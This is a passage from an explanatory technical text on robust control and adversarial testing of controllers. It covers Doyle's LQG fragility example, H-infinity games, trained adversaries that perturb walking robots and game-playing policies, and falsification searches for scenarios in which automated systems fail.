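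Doyle also pointed out that the margins shrink as q or σ grows, although engineers had often reduced the penalty on control effort or assumed more noise, hoping to make a design less sensitive. He advised designers to check the margins of every LQG controller separately.

It is unclear how typical Doyle's example is. In a letter to Doyle titled *doyle counterexample*, Skogestad observed that LQG is now used almost everywhere, usually within model predictive control, which recalculates the best sequence of commands at each step, yet engineers rarely mention the problem. He wondered whether reasonable design choices avoid it. In Doyle's example, no choice of q and σ does, since even with the most favourable values the controller tolerates an actuator at most 6.25% too strong. But Skogestad also noted that the example is unusual in having the same noise enter both states at once. When he designed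 the filter for extremely strong noise that enters only x₂, the controller tolerated actuators from 0.47 to 167 times the expected strength. A simple controller with standard settings and no noise model tolerated any actuator above a third of the expected strength.

So the fragility comes from optimising for one precise description of the noise, and the system itself is not especially hard to control. According to Doyle, the fragility can also occur in systems that are stable without control, though Skogestad asked him for examples. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow overall motion and a fast, lightly damped vibration. Its optimal LQG controller was guaranteed to remain stable only if combined errors in the strength and timing of its commands stayed within about 0.9%.

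### Designing for the worst case

Results like Doyle's encouraged engineers to design for the worst case directly, and George Zames and others introduced H-infinity methods around 1980. An H-infinity design looks for a controller that makes the largest amplification from disturbance to cost as small as possible, or at least keeps it below a chosen limit γ. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, set this up as a game between the controller and an adversary. In a system with a single state, the controller minimises, and the adversary maximises, the total of

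qx² + ru² − γ²δ²

over all time steps. Here x is the state, u the command and δ the adversary's push. The term γ²δ² acts as a price on pushing. If the price is too low, the adversary can gain without limit whatever the controller does. Once γ exceeds a threshold, the game has a solution, and engineers can find both players' best strategies by solving a single equation (a Riccati equation, in matrix form when there are several states). The adversary's best push is a fixed multiple of the position that the system is about to reach, so it pushes the system further in the direction in which it is already displaced. Nobody has to search for this attack, because there is a formula for it.

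The solution guarantees that if the system starts at rest, its total cost is at most γ² times the total squared disturbance, whatever the disturbance is. This bound does not depend on a probability distribution, so it also holds against an opponent who knows the controller perfectly.

The robot that accumulates sideways pushes is a simple example of how the guarantee can worsen performance under random pushes. Suppose its controller can now choose any correction u, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + δₜ, and the penalty at each step is x² + u². The best rule always has the form u = −kx, with a value of k that depends on the aim. The table compares three choices of k under random pushes and under the worst pushes, both with an RMS size of 1. A constant push in one direction is a worst case for all three.

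| Design | Correction k | Cost per step, random pushes | Cost per step, worst pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| Game with γ² = 3 | 0.823 | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| Lowest worst-case cost (γ² = 2) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The fully robust design has a 24% higher average cost than the design that minimizes average cost, but a 45% lower worst-case cost. The intermediate design achieves more than two thirds of this worst-case improvement while raising the average cost by only 7%. The average cost is almost flat near its minimum, so moving k slightly toward the robust design raises it very little but immediately lowers the worst-case cost. In the fully robust design, the average and worst-case costs are equal because the controller cancels the whole displacement at every step. An adversary therefore can't build up displacement over time, and a constant push does no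 more harm than a random one.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues proved bounds on this extra average cost for linear systems in general, assuming that the controller can measure the whole state. When γ is large, the extra cost falls in proportion to 1/γ⁴. It is smaller for systems whose commands can easily move the state in every direction, and larger where disturbances can strongly drive the controlled system. They also simulated a Boeing 747 using a linear model of its motion. Under pure Gaussian noise, the controller designed to minimize average cost did best, and their game-based controller came close. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the game-based controller did better than the average-cost controller, the H-infinity controller and a mixture of the two. It also did best against the mixture of noise and deliberate disturbance they had designed it for. *Performance-Robustness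 Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) extends the analysis to controllers that, like Doyle's, work from incomplete, noisy measurements.

The same norm can be used to calculate how much model error a controller is guaranteed to tolerate. We can treat the error as an unknown device that receives the command and adds an extra push. If the device's output is at most 1% of the size of its input, and the path from the push back to the command amplifies signals by a factor of less than 100, then a signal shrinks each time it goes round the loop and eventually dies out. This is the small-gain theorem. In Doyle's example with d = f = 10, the H-infinity norm of that path is exactly 100, and the steady push in the earlier calculation attains it. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for errors below 1%, and by Doyle's inequality an error of 1% is enough to cause failure.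 A controller that kept the norm to 2 would tolerate any error below 50%.

This guarantee covers only the errors the engineer decides to allow for. If the engineer allows for a wrong actuator strength but the actuator also has a delay that the allowance doesn't cover, the guarantee no longer applies. Allowing for too much makes the controller perform worse, because it has to guard against faults that can't occur. The small-gain theorem is cautious in this way. It covers every device with the stated amplification, including delays and vibrations, so it permits an error of only 1% in either direction, although Doyle's controller can cope with an actuator that is 7% too weak. Methods such as μ-analysis reduce this excess caution by using more detail about where the errors can arise, but the engineer has to supply that detail.

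H-infinity methods also need a reasonably good model, and they generally cope poorly with hard limits, such as the maximum force a motor can exert. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues point out that some systems have no robust controller. In those cases, it may be better to change the machine, for example by adding a sensor.

### Learned policies

Reinforcement learning usually maximises expected reward, and LQG control is the special case in which the system is linear and the reward is minus a quadratic cost. A learning algorithm can therefore arrive at a fragile controller because it learns well. Venkataraman and Seiler demonstrated this on a discrete-time version of Doyle's example. Without using the LQG solution, their algorithm adjusted four policy parameters by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points, taking 100 steps from each, and kept the policy with the best expected reward.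 That policy's cost was only 8.3% above the optimum, but it became unstable if the actuator was more than 1.1% too strong or 3.7% too weak. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from rollouts, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

Two ways of randomising the training had opposite effects on the margins in this example. Adding more random force to the system narrowed them further, while multiplying the command by a random factor, up to 40% above or below 1, widened them. As the range of factors increased, the margins widened and the average cost rose. Random forces disturb the system from outside, whereas a wrong actuator strength changes how the system responds to its own controller, so training on one does not replace training on the other.

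On the flexible aircraft, learned policies with nearly optimal cost varied more in their robustness. Some tolerated errors of little more than 1%, and others tolerated about 30%. An engineer could not have identified the safer ones from their average scores.

Collecting more data is an obvious alternative, and Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues calculated how much it would take. They proved a lower limit on the extra cost of any linear controller that an algorithm learns from N recorded runs, compared with the best controller for the true system. The limit applies once N is large enough, and is proportional to

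(sensitivity of the cost to errors in the model) / (information in one run × N).

In one version of Doyle's example, the actuator's strength is unknown, and a single number σ sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort. As σ approaches zero, the sensitivity grows in proportion to σ^(−3/2), while the information in each run approaches a constant. If σ is a hundred times smaller, the learner therefore needs a thousand times as many runs to reach the same extra cost. Giving the policy a longer history of observations, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, cannot avoid this limit. With few runs, an algorithm that ignores the data and returns a fixed robust controller may do better than one that tries to learn the optimum.

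Engineers can also train a policy directly on the H-infinity objective. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) studies direct search for controllers that perform best on average while staying within a worst-case limit, and argues that this search is easier than the shape of the problem suggests. For nonlinear machines, the solution to the game no longer has a simple formula. Finding it requires the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which takes a lot of computation to solve, so *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) instead uses deep reinforcement learning to find a policy for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers.

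Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, took the same approach with four-legged robots. They trained a walking policy alongside a second network that outputs external forces based on the robot's state, and they constrained the ratio of the policy's cost to the strength of those forces. This ratio corresponds to γ² in the linear game. They tested the policy on real robots, including one walking on its hind legs.

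In the linear game, the formula for the best adversary guarantees that γ limits the ratio for every disturbance. A trained adversary finds only examples, so the ratio it achieves is a lower bound on the worst case, and a better adversary might achieve a higher one. Some researchers try to establish an upper bound for neural controllers, as *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) does for a pendulum within a restricted range of states. For a walking robot, how close the estimate comes to the worst case depends on the adversary used.

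## Training an adversary to disturb a robot over time

For a linear system, a formula gives the most damaging push at every moment. There is no such formula for a walking robot controlled by a neural network, so researchers let the adversary learn by trial and error, often with the same reinforcement-learning algorithms that train the robots.

These algorithms solve Markov decision processes, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Usually the robot's policy is the agent. But once training ends, the policy no longer changes, so the adversary can be the agent and treat the policy as part of the environment, like the robot's joints. The adversary's action is a disturbance, perhaps a 5-newton pull on one foot. The policy responds, the physics produces a new state, and the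 adversary chooses again. The policy has to stay fixed because otherwise the same disturbance would have different effects as the policy changed. If the policy has a memory, its contents are part of the state.

This setup lets the adversary plan ahead. An attack on an image classifier affects one answer at a time, but disturbances to a policy compound along a rollout, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A push that leaves the robot slightly twisted may be harmless by itself but still determine whether the next push makes it fall.

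### The worst case as a Bellman equation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out the mathematics for an adversary that falsifies what the policy observes. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process has the usual states s, actions a, reward R(s, a, s′), transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) and discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. They add a perturbation set B(s), which contains the false states the adversary may present when the true state is s. The adversary picks a false state ŝ from B(s), the policy π acts as if ŝ were true, and the environment moves on from the true state s. For example, if a car's satellite receiver is off by two metres, the car steers for the wrong place, but the error itself doesn't move the car.

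Let V(s) be the lowest expected total of discounted rewards to which any such adversary can hold the policy, starting from s. Then

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The bracket contains the reward for the next step plus the discounted worst-case value of the state that follows. The two sums average over the actions the policy might take and the states that might result. The adversary chooses the false observation that makes this average smallest. An ordinary Bellman equation, the central equation of reinforcement learning, has a maximum over the agent's actions in place of this minimum.

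Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step on a path and γ is 0.99, so that its undisturbed total is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. At each step the adversary can choose between two false readings. One makes the robot stumble, which cuts the reward for that step to 0.5. The other leaves the reward at 1 but steers the robot to the edge of the path, where one more false reading makes it fall and ends the rollout with no further reward. An adversary that minimises only the next reward chooses the stumble every time, and the robot still collects 50. The Bellman equation gives V(edge) = 0 and therefore

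V(path) = min{0.5 + 0.99V(path), 1 + 0.99 × 0} = 1.

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call attacks myopic if they consider only the current step. They contrast these attacks with an adversary that leads a robot into a trap. By letting the robot have its full reward for one step, the adversary reduces the robot's total reward from 50 to 1.

When there are few states, a computer can solve the equation by guessing V, calculating the right-hand side for every state, and using the results as the next guess. Zhang and colleagues proved that this always converges. A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), solved the adversary's problem for an agent that had learned the best route to a target on a small grid with traps. The adversary could misreport the agent's position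 by one cell, and it repeatedly sent the agent into traps. This agent stored its policy in a table, so errors in a neural network can't explain the failure. A policy that also used past observations almost completely withstood the same adversary.

A formula can also give an upper limit on the damage without a search. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant in the 2020 paper's bound. In the corrected version, the policy loses at most 2R/(1 − γ)² times the average amount by which the worst false observation changes its action probabilities, where R is the largest reward in a single step. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000R. Total discounted rewards can't differ by more than 200R, so the bound is useful only if the action probabilities change by less than one percentage point on average.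 Most policies' probabilities change more than that, and only a search can show how much those policies lose.

For a robot, the adversary in such a search is a neural network. At each step of the 2021 method, the network receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which the program reduces if it exceeds the limits. The victim acts on the false observation, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's. After a batch of steps, a standard algorithm adjusts the network to make disturbances that lower the victim's reward more likely. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the result, because a trained network may not reduce the victim's reward to the true minimum.

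### What the adversary may alter and what it knows

The same scheme also works when the adversary alters the commands that a user or navigation system sends to the robot, the actions the policy sends to the motors, or the forces on the robot's body. A false observation does damage only if the policy reacts badly to it, whereas a force moves the robot whatever the policy does. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, lets its adversary alter observations and actions together, because real robots have sensor and actuator errors at the same time.

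Many studies limit the size of a disturbance and also how fast it may change or how often the adversary may attack. *Keep on Going* penalizes the adversary for each step on which it attacks, so it learns to save its attacks for the moments when the robot is most vulnerable.

In a white-box attack, the adversary has the policy's network and can calculate gradients. In a black-box attack, it can only run the policy and observe what happens. Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary this way in 2021, but it needs a great many rollouts and the true state at every step, which an outsider may find hard to get. Engineers testing their own policy have access to all of this and to the network, so they have no reason to restrict themselves to black-box attacks.

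### One-step attacks and trained adversaries

The earliest attacks on learned policies did not plan. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the fast gradient sign method, which comes from research on image classifiers, against policies for four Atari video games. The method changes the picture x that the policy receives by

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ),

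where J is a loss that grows as the policy becomes less likely to take the action it originally preferred. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which each pixel should change to raise this loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction.

With brightness measured from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered picture in that format would erase changes this small. The attacker would therefore have to change the numbers inside the computer rather than alter the screen. When Huang and colleagues allowed large changes to a few pixels instead, the attack on the game Pong drew a fake ball below the real one. The attacks often worked even when the gradients came from another network trained on the same game, though they lowered the score less.

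A one-step attack takes little compute because it needs one gradient per image and no training. But it only makes the policy's preferred action less likely, and the action the policy takes instead may be almost as good. The attack also ignores the later effects of that action.

Results on Ant, a standard simulated task in which a four-legged body has to run forward, show how much these limitations matter. The policy observes 111 numbers, and each attack may change each number by up to 0.15 at every step. The table gives average rewards over 50 rollouts for the same kind of policy. The last figure comes from Sun et al. (2021) and the others from Zhang et al. (2021).

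| Attack on the observations | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 5,261 |
| Gradient attack using the value estimate from the policy's own training | 4,934 |
| Gradient attack that changes the action as much as possible | 1,759 |
| Gradient attack using a value estimate trained for the attack (Robust Sarsa) | 268 |
| Adversary trained by reinforcement learning (SA-RL) | −872 |
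| Trained adversary that uses the victim's gradients (PA-AD) | −2,580 |

Random noise within the same limits reduces the policy's reward by about 7%. Robust Sarsa almost stops the robot, and SA-RL makes it run backwards, which is why the reward is negative.

SA-RL has to learn a separate change for each of the 111 numbers at every step. The task is much harder with pictures, since the Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked received 28,224 pixel values at a time. Sun and colleagues therefore split the work between two parts, a director and an actor. The director learns by reinforcement learning which action the victim should take next, so in an Atari game it chooses among at most 18 actions and doesn't have to deal with individual pixels. The actor then uses the victim's gradients to find a small change to the picture that makes the victim take that action.

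In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21. With ε at only 0.0002, random noise left a policy's score at 21, a one-step gradient attack lowered it to −10, and PA-AD lowered it to −21. SA-RL, trained for the same number of steps, lowered it only to 20. On HalfCheetah, another running task, SA-RL did better, lowering the score to −660, while PA-AD lowered it only to −356. Sun and colleagues proved that a perfect solution to the director's problem would yield the strongest possible adversary, and SA-RL has a similar guarantee. Neither guarantee ensures that training will find such a solution, and in each comparison the weaker method clearly had not found one.

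### The strongest attacks of 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues still described Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD as the state of the art for attacks on observations. The main change is that researchers now run them more thoroughly. Andam and colleagues tested eight methods of training robust policies on three tasks, which makes 24 cases. Because the attacks are sensitive to their settings, the team trained 2,328 adversaries for each case, compared with between 30 and 216 in earlier studies. This took about 1,382 hours of processor time per case. Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three, reduced the policy's average score the most in 13 cases, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three, although the margins were often small. A tester therefore can't rely on the attack that did best in another experiment.

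Other researchers have changed which disturbances the adversary can use. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that small changes to pixels hardly ever alter what a picture shows, so defences that clean up the picture can remove them. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce a false camera picture that fits the preceding ones. It guides the model towards pictures that will make the victim choose a harmful action. In a driving example, SHIFT erases the pedestrians at a crossing from the picture, and the car drives on. They report that SHIFT defeats all known defences and lowers rewards by more than 50% in various environments.

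SHIFT assumes an attacker who sees the true state and controls all of the camera's output. Some of the failures it finds are weak evidence about the policy, because no policy could brake for a pedestrian who is missing from all its observations. They are stronger evidence about the sensors and the danger of relying on a single camera.

Some effective attacks don't need to react to the robot. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tests robot-arm policies learned by imitation against universal perturbations, which add the same fixed pattern to every observation. On the Can task, one policy succeeded in 99% of trials under random noise and in none under a pattern optimised against it. The same pattern cut a simpler policy's success rate from 72% to 1%, although it had not been designed for that policy. On the easier Lift task, where a wrong movement is less likely to ruin the attempt,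 the first policy still succeeded in 97% of trials under a pattern optimised against it.

### Pushing a walking robot

Shi and colleagues applied a trained adversary to ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. They began in simulation with a simple walking policy that used no camera or memory. The robot had to walk forward over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while forces of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis pushed its body.

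The researchers ran four standard tests with random pushes: a constant force, a force that changed every two seconds, a force of maximum size that changed direction every two seconds, and an impact lasting 0.2 seconds. The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials. By the rule of three, the failure rate under such pushes is at most about 0.3%. But an adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time.

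The comparison slightly favors the adversary, which could change its push at every control step, far more often than the random pushes changed. A test with rapidly changing random pushes would have shown how much, if any, of the adversary's advantage came from speed, but speed was probably not the main reason. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a policy under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times per second, and a trained adversary limited to the same maximum force still made the robot fall.

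They also tested whether people could find the weakness, giving each of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes to topple the simple policy in simulation. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 newtons along each axis and to change its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded. Their robots stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds against a trained adversary. To make the comparison fairer, this adversary could change its output only five times per second and, like the volunteers, had no access to the joint readings. But it had hundreds of rounds of training, while the volunteers had five minutes, so the result mainly shows that a quick manual test is likely to miss such a weakness. Shi and colleagues call the contest a first attempt.

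### Why the adversary needs its own reward

SA-RL gives the adversary the victim's reward with the opposite sign. When Shi and colleagues tried this with the walking robot, the adversary never learned to make it fall. The robot's reward included penalties for high motor torques and for failing to follow the commanded speed, among other parts. A robot that walked badly kept collecting penalties, whereas a fall brought a reward of 0. Suppose bad walking earns −0.5 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot's discounted total approaches −50 if it keeps walking badly and is 0 if it falls at once. The adversary therefore gets nearly 50 for keeping the robot walking badly and 0 for making it fall at once.

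Similarly, on Ant, SA-RL produced a score of −872 by making the robot run the wrong way. This shows how low the score can go, but an engineer who wants to know whether the robot will fall has to reward the adversary for making it fall.

Shi and colleagues therefore took 1 point from the adversary for every step on which the robot had not failed. They added smaller rewards when the robot tilted, when its body shook and when its motors exceeded their torque limits. These extra rewards serve as a graded score, like the tilt in the earlier example with twenty switches. The researchers then left out parts of the reward to see which ones mattered:

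| Reward for the adversary | Training rounds until the attack settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 240 | Yes |
| No reward for tilting or shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No reward for excessive torque | 720 | Yes |
| No penalty while the robot stays up | 280 | No |
| Negative of the robot's own reward | 320 | No |

So the extra rewards speed up the search but are not essential. Without the penalty for an upright robot, the adversary probably earned more by keeping the robot wobbling than by making it fall, since a fall would have ended the rewards for wobbling. Slow learning is a common problem with trained adversaries. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) observe in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* that some existing methods need too many samples because they explore poorly.

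The reward also determines which weakness the search finds. With different reward weights, the adversary made the robot's body hit one of its own front legs or overloaded a knee motor. Each training run tended to settle on a single strategy, so one successful attack does not reveal all of a policy's weaknesses.

The first adversaries were also unrealistic. They switched back and forth between the largest positive and negative disturbances, like the worst force on the spring in the previous section. Errors in a real orientation estimate drift more slowly. Shi and colleagues therefore added a smoothness penalty based on the adversary network's weights. If the weights in every layer are small, a small change in the robot's state can produce only a small change in the disturbance. For the attacks on their stronger policy, they also limited the change in the disturbance to a tenth of its maximum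 per 0.02-second step, so the orientation error took at least 0.4 seconds to swing from 3° one way to 3° the other.

### The policy from the DARPA challenge

The stronger policy has a memory and uses measurements of the ground's height at 208 points. It had a much better record, rarely failing in the field. Team CERBERUS used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves.

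Commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet each failed to topple this policy alone, but any two together succeeded. An adversary with two types of disturbance can always leave one at zero, so its best attack is at least as strong as its best attack with either type alone. It is more informative that each type failed alone, because an engineer who tested them separately would have passed the policy all three times. However, a stronger search might still find a successful attack that uses only one type.

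On the real robot, the researchers attacked only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The attack succeeded on flat ground with orientation errors of up to 3° but not with 2°. To avoid damage, they stopped the successful test before the robot hit the floor. The result at 2° doesn't prove the policy is safe at that limit, because they rescaled an existing attack. An adversary trained for the smaller limit might have found a different sequence that worked.

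Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of these failures in ordinary operation is not negligible, because real orientation errors came close to 3° on a flat indoor floor and tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. But the successful attack also depends on the errors and commands coming at the right moments, and the adversary chose them in response to the robot's movements. Shi and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen without an adversary, so the failure could be common on rough ground or so rare that no robot would ever encounter it.

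Stairs may be a harder case than flat ground. In simulated tests on stairs, the adversary first turned the robot towards an edge and then used the edge to trip it. This attack requires planning because the turn does no damage by itself.

Controllers that don't use neural networks can also have this weakness. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, a trained adversary toppled a simulated robot of another make that used model predictive control, a conventional method that calculates movements from a model of the robot.

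### Fine-tuning and the second attack

Shi and colleagues then used an adversary with all three types of disturbance to improve the stronger policy. They continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5% chance that the adversary would replace the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low because frequent falls can make a policy too cautious.

The improvement had little effect on how accurately the robot followed the commanded speed, with the average error changing by no more than 0.008 metres per second across four kinds of terrain. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance under the original policy but recovered under the new one. These tests are useful because they differ from the attack used in training, but they are demonstrations and do not measure a failure rate.

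The researchers also trained a new adversary against the improved policy, but it could not make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot withstood this attack too, while an operator was pushing it.

An experiment with the simple policy shows how much such a result depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. The researchers first allowed sideways pushes in only one direction. The adversary made the robot fall, and they fine-tuned the policy against it. When they then allowed pushes in both directions, a new adversary also made the robot fall, mainly by pushing from the other side.

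The second attack on the stronger policy had similar gaps. It never falsified the terrain scan, though Shi and colleagues suspect that the scan's 208 readings are vulnerable too. They left the scan out partly because their method may not be well suited to producing so many false readings at every step. They also acknowledge that the method can't guarantee finding every weakness.

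## Searching for the scenes and scenarios that cause failure

The trained adversaries that attacked ANYmal chose a new disturbance at every time step and had access to the robot's true state. Testers often have much less access. If the controller comes as a compiled program that outsiders can't read, they can only choose a scenario, run it in a simulator and look at the result. The scenario may be a starting position, the layout of a room or a sequence of events, such as when the car in front brakes and how hard.

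Uesato and colleagues compare methods for this kind of search by the average number of runs they need to find the first failure. Their baseline draws scenarios at random from the ordinary distribution until one causes a failure. A search has to learn from runs that don't fail to beat this baseline.

### Turning a requirement into a score

Falsification means searching for one scenario that makes a system violate a formally stated requirement. Suppose an automated car must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. If d(t) is the gap at time t, the score of a run is

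ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5).

A run with a smallest gap of 12 metres scores 7, and one with a smallest gap of 5.5 metres scores 0.5. The car passed both times, but the second run came closer to a violation, so the search should try more scenarios like it. Once the score drops below zero, the search has found a failure.

Engineers write longer requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at some time in the next ten seconds". Each term has a scoring rule. "Always" and "and" take the smallest of the scores they cover, "at some time" and "or" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools. One of its test systems is a pacemaker that must deliver between 8 and 15 paces in ten seconds. If it delivers N paces, the score is the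 smaller of 15 − N and N − 8, so eleven paces score 3.

These rules can hide progress when a requirement combines quantities on different scales. One requirement in the competition concerns a car with an automatic transmission. If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate this requirement, the car has to go fast while its engine runs slowly. The score is the larger of two numbers: the highest engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the highest car speed. If the engine reaches 3,400 and the car reaches 33, these numbers are 400 and 2, so the score is 400. Raising the car's speed to 36 would meet one of the two conditions for a violation, but the score would still be 400. As *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains, a tool named ForeSee deals with this by using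 a tree search to choose which parts of a requirement to score numerically and treating the others as true or false.

### The cross-entropy method

Once the tester has a score, they need a rule for choosing the next scenario. The cross-entropy method starts with the ordinary distribution of scenarios and shifts it, round by round, toward those with the worst scores.

Suppose z measures how hard the car in front brakes, in standard deviations from its average, and follows a normal distribution. The smallest gap in a run is 15 − 2z metres, so the score is 10 − 2z and the automated car fails when z exceeds 5. Random testing would need about 3.5 million runs, on average, to find a failure. The cross-entropy method works as follows:

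1. Draw 100 values of z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and run each scenario.
2. Keep the ten runs with the lowest scores.
3. Fit a new normal distribution to those ten values of z. Its mean will be about 1.75.
4. Draw 100 new values from this distribution and repeat.

The outcome depends on how the tester sets the standard deviation in step 3. The table shows the expected course of the search if the tester keeps it at 1 and if the tester refits it to the ten worst runs.

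| Round | Mean, spread kept at 1 | Mean, spread refitted | Refitted spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 3.51 | 2.48 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 5.26 | 2.77 | 0.07 |

With the fixed spread, about 7% of the values in the third round exceed 5, so the search almost certainly finds a failure within 300 runs. With the refitted spread, the search stalls because the ten worst runs resemble each other, so each new distribution is narrower than the last and the mean moves less each round. The mean levels off at 2.98, with the cars still about 9 metres apart. A tester could easily mistake this for evidence that the car is safe. To prevent the stall, the tester can set a minimum for the spread or let it shrink more slowly than the mean moves.

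The method also makes no progress when many scenarios have the same score, because the "worst" ten are then chosen at random. If failures occur in two separate places, a single bell curve has to either stretch across all the harmless scenarios between them or cover only one place and miss the other.

### Bayesian optimisation

The cross-entropy method discards most of what it learns, since only the worst runs of the latest round affect the next one. If a single simulation takes hours, as it does for some industrial models, testers would rather use every result. Bayesian optimisation does this by building a statistical model of the score:

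1. Run a small set of scenarios spread over the whole range.
2. Fit a model, usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of every untested scenario and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Choose the scenario that looks most worth running, given both the prediction and the uncertainty.
4. Run it, add the result to the data and repeat from step 2.

Suppose a score below 0 counts as a failure, and the model predicts a score of 2 for scenario A, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a score of 4 for scenario B, with a standard deviation of 3. A has the lower predicted score, but it would fail only if its actual score were more than four standard deviations below the prediction, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. B has a 9% probability of failure. A common rule subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction and runs the scenario with the lowest result.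 This gives 1 for A and −2 for B, so the method runs B. If B does not cause a failure, the model's uncertainty about scenarios near B shrinks, and the search moves elsewhere.

Bayesian optimisation makes little progress when a scenario is described by too many numbers. In one of the competition's systems, a line of five cars, the search sets the first car's throttle and brake in each of 20 time segments, which makes 40 numbers. Even splitting each number's range in half gives about a trillion combinations. After 1,500 runs the model has no data on nearly all of them, so its uncertainty is about equally high everywhere and the search chooses the next run little better than at random.

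Sudden jumps in the score are also hard to model, because the usual Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. For example, pressing the throttle slightly later may make a transmission change gear and alter the rest of the run. Part-X, one of the methods in the competition, divides the range of scenarios into regions and fits a separate model to each, partly to handle these jumps. Fitting a standard Gaussian process also becomes slow after several thousand runs, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of runs.

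### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in ARCH-COMP's falsification category in 2026. The organisers asked each team to try to falsify every requirement in ten separate trials of at most 1,500 simulations each, and compared the tools with uniform random testing. The table gives results for three requirements for the automatic transmission, with inputs in the competition's fixed format. The number in brackets is the average number of simulations in the successful trials.

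| Method | Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | After shifting into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | If the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (48) | 10 of 10 (472) |
| Bayesian optimisation (ConBO-LS) | 5 of 10 (1,132) | 10 of 10 (37) | 6 of 10 (782) |
| Tree search over the requirement (ForeSee) | 8 of 10 (473) | 10 of 10 (40) | 10 of 10 (252) |
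| Reinforcement learning (CRLFal) | 10 of 10 (31) | 10 of 10 (23) | 10 of 10 (53) |
| Language model (GLLMPro) | 10 of 10 (1) | 10 of 10 (161) | 9 of 10 (317) |

Many of the competition's failures are not rare. Under the fixed format, random testing broke 15 of the 29 requirements in all ten trials, sometimes within a couple of runs. It never broke eight others, including the speed limit of 120. It tested that limit in 15,000 runs without a failure, which implies, by the rule of three, that at most about 0.02% of random inputs break it.

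The speed limit is also a case where it helps to know what the inputs mean. To exceed 120, the car needs nearly full throttle and almost no braking the whole time, which random inputs hardly ever produce but any driver would try first. GLLMPro uses GPT-5 to propose inputs, with prompts that keep the original signal names. Its first simulation broke the limit in every trial, though GPT-5 may also have seen this public benchmark in training. For the requirement about fourth gear, where the answer is less obvious, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random testing. Knowing what to aim for does not guarantee success. Another tool, ATheNA, used an extra hand-written score that rewards high throttle and low braking, but it never broke the speed limit.

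The numbers are a poor basis for ranking the methods, and Khandait and colleagues named no winner. The teams ran the experiments on their own machines, and some adjusted their tools to each problem. ConBO-LS had a single budget of 1,500 simulations for all ten transmission requirements, so its figures look worse than they would if it had searched for violations of one requirement at a time.

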